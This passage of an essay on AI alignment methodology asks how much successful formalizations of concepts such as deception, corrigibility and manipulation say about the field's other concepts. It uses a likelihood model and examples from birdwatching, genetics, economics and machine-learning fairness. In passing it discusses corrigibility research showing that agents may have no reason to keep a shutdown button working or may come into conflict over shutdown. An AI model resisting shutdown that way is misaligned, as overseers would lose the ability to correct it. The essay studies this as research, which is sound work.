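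Fernand0 concluded that it makes no sense to say that agent foundations needs more empirical grounding. Fernand0's reasoning was that if the field is possible, its theorems don't need experiments, just as building computers doesn't improve the theory of computation. If it isn't, researchers should do experiments on whatever remains once they have cleared up the confusion. One commenter objected that a theory can help solve the alignment problem only if it describes existing examples of the problem. Fernand0 replied that a theory of simpler but more powerful agents might help people avoid the dangers of complicated ones.

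The division into well-defined and ill-defined tasks reasonably describes how the field could end, but researchers have to choose their work before they know which kind a task is, and experience may help them find out. Altair, whose *Agent foundations* also takes computation as a model, thinks Archimedes couldn't have discovered the theory of computation. Archimedes had people around him as examples of general-purpose computers, but he lacked the experiences that would have pointed him towards the concept. So someone can agree with Fernand0 about what a finished theory of agents would look like and still think today's theorists should spend more time with real AI systems to find the right definitions.

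## How much a run of successes should change one's mind

Theorists have a strong answer on logical uncertainty, a useful definition of deception and no accepted definition of manipulation. This record is evidence about the field's other concepts, but how strong that evidence is depends on how theorists picked the concepts and on what readers accept as a success. A small probability model shows how much each matters.

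### The likelihood ratio

Evidence favours one hypothesis over another if the evidence is more probable under the first. Kotzen (2012), in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, calls this the likelihood principle. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence E favours hypothesis H₁ over hypothesis H₂:

LR = P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂).

Multiplying the odds before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it. Suppose a colleague is late on 60 percent of rainy days and 20 percent of dry ones. If she is late today, the ratio is 3 in favour of rain. Someone indoors who thought rain and dry weather equally likely, with odds of 1 to 1, should now put the odds of rain at 3 to 1, a probability of 75 percent.

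The philosopher Ian Hacking came to doubt that a given ratio represents the same strength of evidence in every application. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues that proper calibration can fix this. Whether or not it can, comparing ratios within one model is safer than treating any of them as an absolute measure of evidence.

### Five successes in six attempts

This model uses invented numbers for illustration. A concept counts as clear if, before anyone formalizes it, its name refers to a single thing and people agree in most cases about whether it applies. The field's concepts are 80 percent clear under the "general clarity" hypothesis and 30 percent clear under "patchy clarity". An attempt to formalize a concept succeeds with probability 0.9 if the concept is clear and 0.2 if it is unclear. The second probability is above zero because formalizing a concept sometimes removes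 the confusion, as it did with infinity. Theorists make six independent attempts, and five succeed.

Suppose they pick concepts at random. The chance that an attempt succeeds is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 under general clarity, and
0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41 under patchy clarity.

The one failure could be any of the six attempts, so the probability of exactly five successes is 6 × 0.76⁵ × 0.24, or about 0.365, under general clarity. Under patchy clarity it is 6 × 0.41⁵ × 0.59, or about 0.041. The ratio is about 8.9 to 1, so someone who started out undecided between the two should now think general clarity about 90 percent likely.

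If theorists pick at random only half the time, and otherwise pick a concept that is clear under either hypothesis, the success rates rise to 0.83 and 0.655, and the ratio falls to about 1.6. An undecided reader moves only to 62 percent. If theorists always pick clear concepts, the success rate is 0.9 under both hypotheses, the ratio is exactly 1, and the reader should stay at 50 percent.

Substituting an easier version of a concept has a similar effect, even when theorists pick concepts at random. Suppose readers count the easier version as a success, so that attempts on unclear concepts "succeed" with probability 0.7. The success rates are then 0.86 and 0.76, a ratio of about 1.1.

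| How theorists pick, and what counts as success | Success rate, general clarity | Success rate, patchy clarity | Likelihood ratio | Share of successes on clear concepts, patchy clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.76 | 0.41 | 8.9 | 66% |
| Half at random, half from clear concepts | 0.83 | 0.655 | 1.6 | 89% |
| Only from clear concepts | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 100% |
| At random, with easier versions accepted | 0.86 | 0.76 | 1.1 | 36% |

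### What selection spares and substitution does not

Selection and substitution both bring the ratio close to 1, but only substitution weakens the evidence that a success gives about the particular concept. If easier versions don't count, success is 4.5 times as probable for a clear concept as for an unclear one (0.9 against 0.2), however theorists pick the concept. If readers accept easier versions, success is only about 1.3 times as probable (0.9 against 0.7). Under patchy clarity, a randomly picked concept has a 30 percent chance of being clear. A success raises that chance to 66 percent, or to only 36 percent if easier versions count.

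Selecting concepts for their tractability can remove the evidence that successes give about other concepts without weakening the evidence about the formalized ones. Logical induction is just as informative about logical uncertainty if MIRI chose the problem because it was tractable. Substituting a simpler concept for the intended one weakens both kinds of evidence. A proof about shutdown that readers take as a proof about corrigibility is weak evidence about corrigibility and about every other concept.

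Selection can even make the remaining concepts less likely to be clear than the field as a whole. In a field of forty concepts, 32 are clear under general clarity and 12 under patchy clarity. If theorists pick six clear ones to formalize, 26 of the remaining 34 are clear under general clarity (76 percent, down from 80), and only 6 of 34 are clear under patchy clarity (18 percent, down from 30).

Researchers weaken the evidence much less when they deliberately look for muddled concepts. If half the picks are random and the other half are muddled concepts, the success rates under the two hypotheses are 0.48 and 0.305, and five successes in six still give a likelihood ratio of about 7.2. The muddled concepts seldom succeed under either hypothesis, so a run of successes must come largely from the random picks.

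### Which facts about the search to take for granted

These calculations assume that readers know how theorists picked their concepts. Kotzen uses a version of Eddington's fishing story to discuss how to use such knowledge. Someone catches one large fish and wonders whether the pond holds mostly large ones. If the net cannot hold small fish, the fish caught was certain to be large whatever the pond contained, so its size is no evidence either way.

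Kotzen argues against taking everything known about the search as given before comparing the two probabilities. One of the known facts is that the search ended with a large fish, and taking that as given makes the catch certain under every hypothesis. Even a catch from a net with tiny holes would then provide no evidence.

A critic of formalization could mistakenly dismiss a run of successes by saying that of course the formalized concepts turned out to be formalizable. This objection would dismiss any run of successes, even six with concepts chosen at random. The critic should take as given how theorists chose the concepts, but not whether their attempts succeeded.

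Kotzen also describes a prisoner who faces a firing squad and survives. The shooters either meant to miss or fired at random in the prisoner's direction. The prisoner could not have observed being killed, but survival still seems to be evidence that the shooters meant to miss. Similarly, readers see only the definitions that somebody managed to write, but those definitions can still be informative if the attempts to write them could have failed.

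The number of clear concepts in a field can also be evidence. The ratio of 1 for theorists who pick only clear concepts assumes that there are enough of them under either hypothesis. That holds in a field of forty concepts, but in a field of ten, patchy clarity would provide only three. Finding six clear concepts there would refute patchy clarity, even if the theorists hadn't yet proved anything about them.

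### Failures that readers never hear about

Suppose theorists pick at random and readers see five successes and one failure, but nobody reported the other failures. Each success multiplies the ratio by 0.76/0.41, or about 1.85, and each failure by 0.24/0.59, or about 0.41. Two hidden failures reduce the ratio from 8.9 to about 1.5. Three reduce it to 0.6, which slightly favours patchy clarity. With six hidden failures, the full record is five successes in twelve attempts, which favours patchy clarity by about 25 to 1.

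A reader who sees only successes and doesn't know how many attempts there were can conclude very little. We would expect five successes from about seven attempts under general clarity and from about twelve under patchy clarity. Even a rough count of the attempts would help. A reader who knew that twelve theorists had each tried to define a different concept could infer the seven failures from the missing definitions.

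Hidden failures can also change how much a success supports its own concept. Effingham and Price (2017) discuss a similar question in epidemiology in *Multiple studies and weak evidential defeat*. A study links an exposure to a disease, and a reader then learns that researchers also tested the exposure against other, independent outcomes. Effingham and Price report Kotzen's view that the reader's confidence in the original link should stay the same, even once the other results are known, but argue that it can change depending on those results.

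In the model, results for other concepts should change a reader's confidence that a given concept was clear, because they are evidence about what share of the field's concepts are clear. An undecided reader who sees one success with a randomly picked concept should think it about 85 percent likely that this concept was clear. If attempts with five other randomly picked concepts all failed, the figure drops to 66 percent, and if all five succeeded, it rises to 94 percent. These other results would make no difference to a reader who already knew the share of clear concepts.

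Repeated attempts at the same concept cause a related problem. If five theorists independently try to formalize an unclear concept, each with a 0.2 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67, which is close to the 0.7 in the substitution example. These attempts help the field by producing a real definition, but a reader who hears only about the successful attempt will overestimate how clear the concept was beforehand.

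### What would make the model wrong

The ratio of 8.9 depends heavily on the invented numbers. If 60 percent of concepts were clear under general clarity and 40 percent under patchy clarity, random picks would succeed at rates of 0.62 and 0.48, and the same record would give a ratio of only 2.6. The true share could also be 50 or 5 percent, and a fuller model would spread probability over the whole range. Clarity also comes in degrees, since people can agree about ordinary cases of manipulation while disagreeing about unusual ones.

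Assuming independence probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because one advance can produce several successes, as on MIRI's agenda. In the extreme case, where all five successes are applications of a single idea, the record amounts to one success and one failure. The ratio is then 1.85 × 0.41, or about 0.75, which slightly favours patchy clarity.

The model also fixes in advance how often attempts on unclear concepts succeed. If theorists picked only unclear concepts, five successes in six attempts would have a probability of about 0.0015 under both hypotheses, so the ratio would be 1. Such a record should still change one's mind, because it would suggest that unclear concepts are much easier to formalize than the fixed rate implies, which is good news about the remaining concepts.

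The most important assumption may be that tractable concepts are clearer than the others. If they are not, successes with tractable concepts are as informative as successes with concepts picked at random, and the ratio stays at 8.9.

### Checks that restore the evidence

The simplest protection against selection effects is to list the important concepts before anyone knows which ones can be formalized. The list would not be a random sample, but the record of successes and failures would then cover the concepts people most need to understand. MIRI's 2014 agenda was a list fixed in advance, though tractability was one of the criteria for inclusion.

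Such a list only helps if readers look at all of it. Suppose it has twelve concepts, of which theorists formalize five, fail to formalize one and never try the other six. The full record would favour general clarity by about 360 to 1 if attempts at those six would all have succeeded, but patchy clarity by 25 to 1 if they would all have failed. The untried concepts could therefore matter more than all the results so far.

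Recording why theorists picked each concept also helps. When half the picks are easy and readers cannot tell which, five successes in six give a ratio of 1.6. If readers know which three picks were random and which three were easy, the ratio depends on where the failure fell. It is 6.4 if the failure was among the easy picks, because all three random picks succeeded, and 1.4 if it was among the random ones. For failures, a brief record of the concept's name, the dates and the fact that the theorist gave up would be enough to correct the count, even if nobody can explain what went wrong.

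None of this prevents substitution. Preventing it requires testing the definition itself. *3C's*, a LessWrong post about finding True Names, describes a procedure that ends with such a test. Its example is purpose, as in "the heart's purpose is to pump blood". The first step is to identify what people mean by this, which is roughly that something has optimized the heart to pump blood. The next is to find a pattern in the world that different people recognize. For example, people who know nothing about evolution can still look at a heron and see that its parts are all in unusual states that fit together.

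The final step, corroboration, checks whether the pattern has the other properties people expect of purpose, much like Wentworth's test for a True Name. This check is needed because everyone also recognizes patterns that are not purpose, such as dogs. A reader of the post asked how it would distinguish a large beak that evolved for eating certain food from one that spread by accident. The reply was that a beak adapted to the food should suit it in several ways, such as shape as well as size, and an accident would not produce that match.

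When a derived property doesn't fit, *3C's* recommends revising the pattern, but it also allows that the original intuition may have been wrong. This is reasonable, since intuitions about infinity were wrong, but it also makes it easy to save a bad definition. Another commenter thought a mismatch could mean the theorist had found a better concept, or a useful neighbouring one. That may well be true, but a neighbouring concept should count as a new entry on the list, not as a success for the old one.

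Fixing the tests in advance makes them harder to evade. Before writing any mathematics, a theorist could list the cases that a definition of manipulation must include and exclude, and say which of these judgments are firm enough to justify rejecting a definition that violates them. Tests can also target likely weak points. In *Traps of formalization in deconfusion*, Shimi describes looking for cases where his formalization of goal-directedness could barely distinguish a goal from its opposite.

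*Math That Clicks* recommends a two-way correspondence, in which the concept "should jump out of the math". One could test for this by removing the names from a definition and asking mathematicians what it describes. But an intuitive description can seem right and still miss something essential. One reader of the post objected that a contraction mapping is more than a function that brings points closer together. For example, the function x + 1/x brings any two numbers from 1 upwards closer together, but it increases every number, so it leaves none unchanged. A true contraction has to shrink every distance by at least some fixed proportion, and on the same set of numbers it would always leave exactly one number unchanged.

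Agreement between independent formalizations is good evidence against substitution, because a hard concept usually has several easier versions and teams may choose different ones. Suppose an unclear concept has five easier versions, and two teams each "succeed" with probability 0.7 by formalizing one of the five at random. The chance that both succeed and agree is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.2, or about 0.1. If the concept is clear, each team succeeds with probability 0.9, and successful teams always agree, the chance is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Two successes that agree are therefore about eight times as probable if the concept is clear.

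But if both teams choose whichever version best fits the mathematics they know, they will agree about unclear concepts too, and the ratio falls to 0.81/0.49, or about 1.7. In the formal work on corrigibility, for example, several groups modelled shutdown, which suited the existing mathematics, so their agreement does not show that shutdown is the essence of corrigibility. Agreement among teams with different training and tools would be better evidence.

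Wentworth advises testing a concept on different uses. He recommends formalizing it for one application first, because the constraints are easier to see in context, and then applying what was learned to the others, but he warns against putting the others off indefinitely. He generally doesn't expect a good result from fewer than three use cases, and compares the process to triangulating a point on a map. He suggests choosing cases that feel as different from each other as possible while still seeming to involve the same phenomenon.

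In the model, testing on extra uses makes a run of successes more informative only if those uses differ from the first. Suppose attempts on unclear concepts appear to succeed with probability 0.7, of which 0.2 is real successes and 0.5 is easier versions built for one use. If an easier version has an even chance of suiting each of two very different extra uses, only a quarter of the easier versions pass both tests, and the success rate for unclear concepts falls to 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.325. If clear concepts still succeed at the old rate, five successes in six now give a ratio of about 4.2 instead of 1.1. If the extra uses are nearly the same as the first, they rule out none of the easier versions and the ratio stays at 1.1.

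For corrigibility, the three uses could be switching a system off, changing its goals and getting it to report a broken safety measure. Nayebi's design does well on switching the system off but gives it no reason to report a broken safety measure, so this check would have revealed the substitution.

### The Patagonia picnic table effect

A plausible story about selection can fail when someone measures the effect. American birdwatchers talk of the Patagonia picnic table effect, named after a roadside rest stop near Patagonia, Arizona, where one bird never before recorded in the United States led to the discovery of another. They say a rare bird attracts a crowd, which then finds more rare birds because so many people are looking.

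Laney, Hallman and colleagues tested this in *The influence of rare birds on observer effort and subsequent rarity discovery* (2021), using ten years of records from eBird, an online database where birdwatchers submit a checklist for each outing. They examined 273 events in which someone reported one of 81 extremely rare species. For each event, they compared the checklists submitted nearby with those from the same place in the weeks before and after. About half the events were in southern Arizona, south Texas or Florida, where rare birds are more common anyway, so a comparison with the whole country would have seemed to confirm the story even if crowds made no difference.

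After a whiskered tern appeared at Cape May Point in New Jersey in 2014, birdwatchers submitted 161 checklists in one day, compared with a previous average of 32. But Laney and colleagues found no significant increase during such surges in the rate at which people discovered further rarities, either per day or per checklist. The rate was about 8 per 1,000 checklists both during the surges and at other times.

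The effect may still happen sometimes. More checklists should mean more discoveries per day if each checklist is as likely as before to include a new rarity, and such discoveries are so uncommon that the study could have missed a modest increase. The study also left out events that began with somewhat less rare birds, and it had no data on the birdwatchers' skill. But birdwatchers had repeated the story for years based on anecdotes, and the first careful test didn't support it.

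There is decent evidence that alignment researchers favour tractable problems, but nobody has measured whether the concepts they formalize were clearer than the others to begin with. Someone could test this by taking a list of informal concepts, asking many readers which example cases fit each one, and recording how often they agree. A few years later, they could compare the concepts that theorists had formalized with the rest. If readers had agreed equally often about both groups, selection would have done little to weaken the evidence from successful formalizations.

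## Whether it pays to start with tractable problems

Theorists who formalize the easy concepts first may be working in the right order, even though their successes are weaker evidence that the remaining concepts can be formalized. Similarly, a surgeon who operates first on the patients most likely to recover may save the most lives, but learns little about the other patients' chances. Wentworth's charge that most of the field works on whatever is easiest is serious only if the easy work doesn't help with the hard problems.

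### The case for soluble problems

The biologist Peter Medawar called research "the art of the soluble". He thought good scientists study the most important problems they think they can solve, because their job is to solve problems, not merely grapple with them. Much of the history of science fits this view. Astronomers could predict the orbits of planets long before anyone could say much about turbulence, and nobody thinks they should have started with turbulence. But a theorist who picks the most soluble problem regardless of its importance follows only half of Medawar's advice. Even the full advice would be wrong for alignment if a long run of solved problems left the important ones no closer to a solution.

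The mathematician George Pólya gave similar advice in *How to Solve It*: someone stuck on a problem should first try to solve an easier, related one. One of his examples is finding the diagonal of a box. If the box is 3 units long, 4 wide and 12 high, the diagonal of its floor is 5, by Pythagoras's theorem. That diagonal and the height are the shorter sides of another right-angled triangle, so the diagonal of the box is √(5² + 12²) = 13. The easier problem helps because the solution to the harder one uses both its answer and its method. The advice fails if nobody returns to the original problem, or if solving the easier one doesn't help to solve it.

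Starting with an easy concept can be the best plan if solving it helps with a hard one, as an example with invented numbers shows. In the example, a theorist has two years to work. A hard concept is worth 100 points, and each year of work on it has a 5 percent chance of success. Easy concepts are worth 5 points each, and a year's work on one has an 80 percent chance. On average, two years on the hard concept yield 9.75 points, a year on an easy concept followed by a year on the hard one yields 9, and two years on easy concepts yield 8. If success with the easy concept doubles the chance of success with the hard one, the second plan's average rises to 13.

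The case for starting with tractable problems depends partly on tools transferring from easy problems to hard ones, and some have. The reflective oracles from MIRI's early theory reappear in the best recent model of agents that are part of their environment, and logical induction was proved to have a self-trust property that nobody had designed into it. But these transfers are all between closely related problems about ideal reasoners. The closest thing to a transfer to manipulation is probably Demski's account of legitimate changes of opinion, which resembles a property of logical inductors but leaves open which changes people should trust. If someone finds a good definition of manipulation that owes nothing to the earlier formal work, this part of the case will have failed for one of the concepts that matter most.

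A failed formalization can also show where the difficulty lies. The failure of the formula in the 2015 corrigibility paper revealed a new problem: an agent that is indifferent to its shutdown button has no reason to keep the button working. A failure is less informative if it comes from a simplification in the model and disappears in a more realistic one. Researchers can check this by dropping the simplification and seeing whether the difficulty remains, as Thornley did when he derived conflicts over shutdown from weaker assumptions than expected utility maximization.

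The last argument for starting with tractable problems is that tractability may be a sign of clarity. If theorists make progress on a concept because people already agree about it, their definitions are more likely to be adequate, and starting there avoids wasting years on words that refer to nothing. This may well be true, but anyone who relies on it can't also treat the successes as good evidence that the field's concepts are generally clear. The argument would be false if readers agreed about examples of neglected concepts as often as about examples of formalized ones.

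Other arguments for mathematical safety work apply whichever concepts theorists choose. The work needs little computing power or skilled programming. Nobody knows how soon very capable AI systems will arrive, so work that takes decades may still be in time. Several problems that experimenters now study began as theoretical ones. Methods that work on today's systems may not work on systems far more capable than people, and theory may be the only way to prepare for those. Some defenders add that theory is unlikely to make AI systems more capable, though others have been uneasy about how close their ideas about agents are to ideas about building better agents.

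These are good reasons for somebody to do mathematical work, though they would weaken if experimenters stopped getting their problems from theory, or if experimental methods kept working as systems became more capable. But they give little support to choosing concepts for their tractability. If theory is valuable because it prepares researchers for systems that nobody can safely test, its definitions have to hold up under strong optimization. An easy definition that leaves out the main danger would be least useful for those systems.

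### A fairly good gene

Other fields have more data on what happens after an early success. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) examines whether information about past attempts can make a group of researchers less likely to find the best answer, using a mathematical model, a laboratory experiment and forty years of genetics records.

In the model, several agents choose among projects over two periods. Each project's value may be low, medium or high. After the first period, everyone sees the value of each chosen project. In the second, agents can pick any project, including one that someone else discovered. Several agents can pick the same project without reducing its value.

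One of the paper's examples has five agents and five projects. Each project is worth 0 with probability 0.7, 6 with probability 0.1 and 15 with probability 0.2, for an average of 3.6. If the agents know nothing at the start, they spread out and try all five. There is a 67 percent chance that at least one project is worth 15, and everyone can switch to it in the second period. Each agent earns about 14.6 on average over the two periods.

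Now suppose the agents learn at the start that one project is worth 6. An agent who picks it twice earns 12. An agent who alone tries an unknown project, then keeps it if it is worth 15 and otherwise switches to the known one, earns on average 3.6 in the first period and 7.8 in the second, for a total of 11.4. Every agent therefore picks the known project, and nobody finds one worth 15. The accurate information lowers each agent's earnings by about 2.6 points.

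The agents are behaving rationally, and the information isn't harmful in itself. If they had all agreed to explore the other four projects in the first period, they would have earned about 14.9 each, slightly more than with no information. They don't explore because an agent who tries something new gives up earnings alone, while everyone shares the benefit. Learning that a project is worth 0 doesn't cause this problem, because it gives nobody a reason to stop looking.

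The experiment turned this into a game in which 180 participants, in groups of five, looked for gems hidden in five mountains. Each mountain had a 60 percent chance of holding a topaz, the least valuable gem, and a 20 percent chance each of holding a ruby or a diamond. At the start of some of the 720 rounds, the experimenters revealed one gem. Revealing a ruby reduced the group's earnings by about 5 percent compared with revealing nothing. It also reduced the share of hidden mountains the group explored by 39 percentage points and made the group 56 percent less likely to find a diamond when there was one. Revealing a topaz had no significant effect.

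To test this on real research, Hoelzemann and colleagues graded the genes linked to several thousand diseases by the strength of the evidence for each link. They then compared diseases according to the strongest link that scientists had found by 2000. For example, a 1982 study found moderate evidence linking one gene to Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of "good" cholesterol. Much of the later research focused on that gene, and scientists found the gene that causes the disease only in 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, found only weak links. Scientists searched more widely and found the cause in 1991.

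Across all the diseases, those with a moderately promising gene by 2000 were less likely to have a later breakthrough than those with only weak candidates. The paper gives the difference as 11 percentage points in one place and 16 in another, and the average delay as 1.7 or 2.8 years.

The delay also appeared among diseases for which scientists had found a strong gene by 2019, so it isn't fully explained by diseases that have a moderately important gene and nothing better to find. Some diseases may also be harder to study. To address this, the researchers used the fact that a human gene is cheaper to investigate if laboratory mice have a version of it. Genes with a mouse version appeared in the literature 2.6 years earlier on average, and were about 27 percent more likely to have been studied before 2000. For some diseases, more of these convenient genes happen to be moderately promising,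 which makes an early distraction more likely for reasons that have little to do with the disease. Those diseases also had fewer and later breakthroughs. A remaining weakness is that the grade depends partly on how many sources support a link, so it measures attention as well as importance.

The part about mice is direct evidence that scientists choose what to study by convenience. But the study gives no reason to avoid starting with tractable problems, because the harm came from an early result good enough to discourage further exploration. It bears more on when to stop working on an easy problem. For alignment, it suggests that a partly adequate definition may be more likely to end the search than one that fails outright. That would fit the history of corrigibility, where theorists kept refining models of shutdown and did little formal work on repair, though a single case can't show that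 the first caused the second. The danger may be even greater in alignment, because theorists may not be able to tell how good a definition is, whereas players in the experiment could see that a ruby wasn't a diamond.

The study also suggests a remedy. When a gem lost its value after three players had chosen it, revealing a ruby reduced exploration by only about 20 percentage points and no longer reduced earnings. When a gem lost its value after one player had chosen it, the effect disappeared. Similarly, in genetics the effect was strong for diseases few scientists studied and insignificant for those many studied. MIRI's 2014 rule of leaving out problems that already had an active community should work the same way, because it gives researchers less reason to gather around an existing result.

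### What economists could not model

The economist Krugman, in *The Fall and Rise of Development Economics*, describes a field that lost good ideas for decades because economists could not formalize them. In 1943 Paul Rosenstein-Rodan argued that a poor country could be trapped in poverty. A modern shoe factory might lose money if it opened alone, because few people could afford its shoes, but make a profit if many other industries modernized at the same time and paid their workers more. This idea, called the Big Push, influenced economists and governments for about fifteen years.

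Rosenstein-Rodan's theory depends on economies of scale, which let a large factory make shoes at a lower cost per pair than a small one. Firms with economies of scale tend to grow large enough to influence prices, but economists at the time could only model whole economies in which no firm could do that. As the profession came to expect mathematical models, a paper like Rosenstein-Rodan's became unpublishable. By the time Krugman was a student in the 1970s, the theory seemed "not so much wrong as meaningless".

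In 1989 Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny published a model that made sense of it, which Krugman presents in a simplified form. Suppose each good has ten workers available to make it. With traditional methods, each worker earns a wage of 1 and makes one unit, which sells for 1. A modern factory needs four workers to run, plus 0.4 more for each unit it makes, and has to pay a wage of 1.4. If one factory opens alone, it can sell only the ten units that people already buy, so it earns 10, pays its eight workers 11.2 and loses 1.2. If every industry modernizes, each factory employs all ten of its workers and makes 15 units. People can now afford to buy all 15, so the factory earns 15, pays 14 in wages and makes a profit of 1.

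With these numbers, the trap exists only if modern wages are between 1.25 and 1.5 times traditional ones. Below that range a single factory is profitable, and above it modernizing loses money even if all firms do it together. So Rosenstein-Rodan's supporters were wrong to make the trap sound inevitable, and mainstream economists were wrong to call the idea nonsense on the grounds that a rational firm would surely adopt better technology. This would have been hard to see without a model.

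Krugman compares the lost decades to the history of European maps of Africa. Fifteenth-century maps showed Timbuktu and the River Niger, along with people whose mouths were in their stomachs. As mapmakers began to require reliable measurements, the coastline became accurate and the imaginary people disappeared, but so did the real cities and rivers of the interior. Explorers with better instruments eventually filled in the interior again. Krugman thinks that progress may require this sort of temporary loss, and that economists were basically right to insist on models, because ideas without a model soon lose their influence.

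The neglected idea came back in a better form, which is a strong defence of tractable work. But its recovery came 31 years after the last classic book of the old theory, and meanwhile the simpler view spread to the World Bank and influenced policy in poor countries. Krugman isn't sure policy would otherwise have been much better. In alignment, a delay that long could matter a great deal if the neglected concept described a real danger.

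The delay in modelling the Big Push may not have been necessary either. Krugman explains that the techniques for modelling large firms became available only in the 1970s, but admits that the final model, with its two equations and one diagram, could apparently have been written in 1955. If so, the idea went unmodelled partly because economists who liked simple models weren't looking at it, and those who valued it had given up on models. Another idea about development, Arthur Lewis's account of surplus labour, did flourish in those years. Krugman considers it less interesting than the Big Push and thinks the evidence for it is weak, but Lewis had left out economies of scale, so other economists could model it with the tools they had.

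The Big Push story is also subject to a selection effect. Economists know the Big Push was a good idea because somebody recovered it, and an equally good idea that nobody recovered would still look like nonsense. Krugman advises economists to look for insights among people who don't write models, then adds, "Strangely, though, I can't think of any," which may not be entirely a joke.

*Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics* (Akerlof, 2020) argues that economics rewards "hard" work, meaning work with precise methods, over "soft" work, and so ignores important problems that are difficult to approach in a hard way. Earlier slides, *Sins of Omission* (Akerlof, 2017), describe this as a multi-tasking problem. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers will spend less time on everything the test doesn't measure, even if they never decide that those things are unimportant.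 Similarly, a profession that recognizes only simple models and statistics as economics draws attention towards problems that are easy to pursue and away from difficult ones.

Krugman and Akerlof agree about the bias, but Krugman expects better tools to correct it eventually, while Akerlof wants journals and universities to tolerate a wider range of methods now. The history of the Big Push partly supports both views. The idea needed a model before most economists would believe it, but somebody also had to keep it in print for thirty years. For alignment, this is a reason to keep publishing informal work on manipulation even if every attempt to define it fails.

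### Fairness as a formula

Something similar has already happened with fairness in machine learning. When companies and courts began using predictive software for hiring and bail, computer scientists proposed many mathematical definitions of fairness and designed software to satisfy them. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst et al., 2019) argues that much of this work fell into a "formalism trap" by treating such definitions as if they captured the whole concept.

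One example comes from American employment law. Regulators look more closely at an employer who selects people from one group at less than 80 percent of the rate for another. If a firm hires 30 percent of the men who apply and 20 percent of the women, the ratio is 67 percent, which is below the threshold. Computer scientists turned this rule into a formal measure of bias. But in law the ratio is only the first step. The employer can reply that the test it used was necessary for the job, and the applicant can then try to show that an equally good and less discriminatory test was available. The formal measure includes only the ratio, which is easy to compute, and omits the argument that decides the case.

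Selbst and colleagues identify three features of fairness that formal definitions leave out. Fairness depends on procedure, since firing someone because of their race is illegal but firing the same person for another reason may not be. It depends on context, because only some of the distinctions people draw are wrong. It is also politically contested, so building one definition into software takes a side. Leaving these features out is a form of substitution, and Selbst and colleagues write that fairness can then look solved "only because it has been defined so narrowly".

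Formalization did help clarify the dispute over COMPAS, however. COMPAS is software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica objected that its error rates differed between racial groups, and the company replied that its predictions were equally accurate for each group. Both could be right. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend and 20 of 100 in another. The software flags 80 percent of the reoffenders in each group, and 80 percent of the people it flags do reoffend. In the first group it flags 50 people, 10 of them wrongly, so it wrongly flags 20 percent of those who would not have reoffended. In the second it flags 20 people, 4 of them wrongly, which is only 5 percent of those who would not have reoffended.

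Writing the definitions down revealed that people who agreed on wanting fairness had incompatible things in mind, and they couldn't use mathematics to decide which to choose. Selbst and colleagues suggest that an employer sorting applications might worry less about wrongly letting someone through, because an interview follows, while a court might worry most about wrongly keeping someone in jail.

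Fairness is probably an extreme case. People disagree about fairness partly because their interests conflict, whereas nearly everyone wants an AI system to leave its off switch working. Manipulation is more like fairness, because people who agree on the facts still disagree about which influences are acceptable. Selbst and colleagues also don't measure how often researchers fell into the trap, and they acknowledge that many researchers knew what their definitions left out.

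The field's later development is more encouraging for the defence. *Fairness and Abstraction* appeared at the field's own conference, and two years later *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean et al., 2021) found the field actively engaging with such criticism. Researchers had begun to study how people could contest a decision, and were increasingly willing to discuss cases where nobody should use the technology at all. The field broadened despite its narrow start, but it had help that alignment theory mostly lacks. Lawyers, journalists and defendants could point to real decisions that satisfied a definition of fairness and still seemed unfair.

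Andrus and colleagues think AI safety is less reflective about its assumptions than the other fields they compare. They argue that each field gains authority over a public problem by presenting it as technically tractable, and they cite how value alignment is treated as a problem of inferring a person's goals from behaviour. This suggests that outsiders who know about manipulation from other settings, such as advertising or elder care, could be useful critics of the technical work's definitions, though it doesn't show that the work is wrong.

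### When proof becomes cheap

Tractability depends on the tools available, and those have changed quickly. In the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reported that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are quick ways to calculate the determinant of a large table, but the proofs establish that, over ordinary numbers, no method using a polynomial number of additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent.

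VP ≠ VNP is itself an example of Pólya's advice to try an easier related problem. Leslie Valiant introduced VP and VNP as an algebraic counterpart to the complexity classes P and NP, and the algebraic question looked more approachable. A proof that VP ≠ VNP doesn't settle whether P equals NP. According to Aaronson, both proofs also come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step. Lean can check that the theorem follows from Valiant's definitions, but not whether those definitions were a good counterpart to P and NP. Valiant had to choose them in the late 1970s, long before any machine could have written the proof.

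If proofs become cheap, concepts that were intractable only because the theorems were hard should become as attractive as the easy ones. Concepts that are hard to define should become cheaper too, but less attractive by comparison. Suppose a machine can now prove in one day whatever used to take a theorist weeks or months:

| Concept | Days to define | Days to prove, before | Total before | Total after |
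|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to define, easy theorems | 10 | 40 | 50 | 11 |
| Easy to define, hard theorems | 10 | 130 | 140 | 11 |
| Hard to define, easy theorems | 100 | 40 | 140 | 101 |

The concept that is hard to define takes 2.8 times as much work as the easiest one before the change, and about nine times as much afterwards. This gives a theorist who wants to publish as many results as possible more reason to avoid it, even though it now takes less work than it did. Manipulation seems to belong in the bottom row, since work on it isn't held up by a difficult theorem, and the theorist's scarcest skill is then choosing the right definition.

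The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained in 2025 why AI systems may help less with definitions. He sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some work aims to raise a number, such as a score on a test of honesty. Researchers can check the predictions of ordinary experimental science and the proofs of mathematics. But people can evaluate conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, predictions about the distant future and some political debates, where disagreements tend to last.

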